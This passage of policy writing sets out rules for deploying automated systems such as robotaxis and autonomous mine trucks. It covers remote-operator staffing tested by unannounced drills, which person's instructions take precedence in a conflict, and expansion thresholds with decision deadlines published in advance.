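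Staffing rules should cover the busiest hour an operator can reasonably expect. In the earlier example of a power cut, keeping up with the requests would have taken at least 40 remote workers, twice as many as were on duty. The operator could hire more, arrange backup or redesign its cars to send fewer requests. A regulator could then test the arrangement with an unannounced drill, which would also give the workers practice. The same approach would work for a customer-service desk, where the operator could switch off its AI agent for an hour and measure how long customers wait.

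Rules also have to specify whose instructions take precedence when they conflict, as aviation authorities did after the Überlingen collision. In a mine, only the person who approached a stopped truck should be able to release it. In a city, firefighters need a way to move a stalled robotaxi without waiting on hold, and the company's remote workers need to see that the firefighters have taken control.

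Finally, the regulator should publish the conditions for expansion before it sees the results. For example, a city might let robotaxis grow from 5% to 10% of a district's traffic if, over the previous year, mixed encounters injured no more people per encounter than those between human drivers, and remote workers answered nearly every request within a minute, including during a drill. If either condition wasn't met, robotaxis would stay at 5% or return to a lower share until the operator fixed the problem. The regulator should also have a deadline for its decision, because on RAND's assumptions an open-ended delay could cause more deaths than the faults it was meant to catch.
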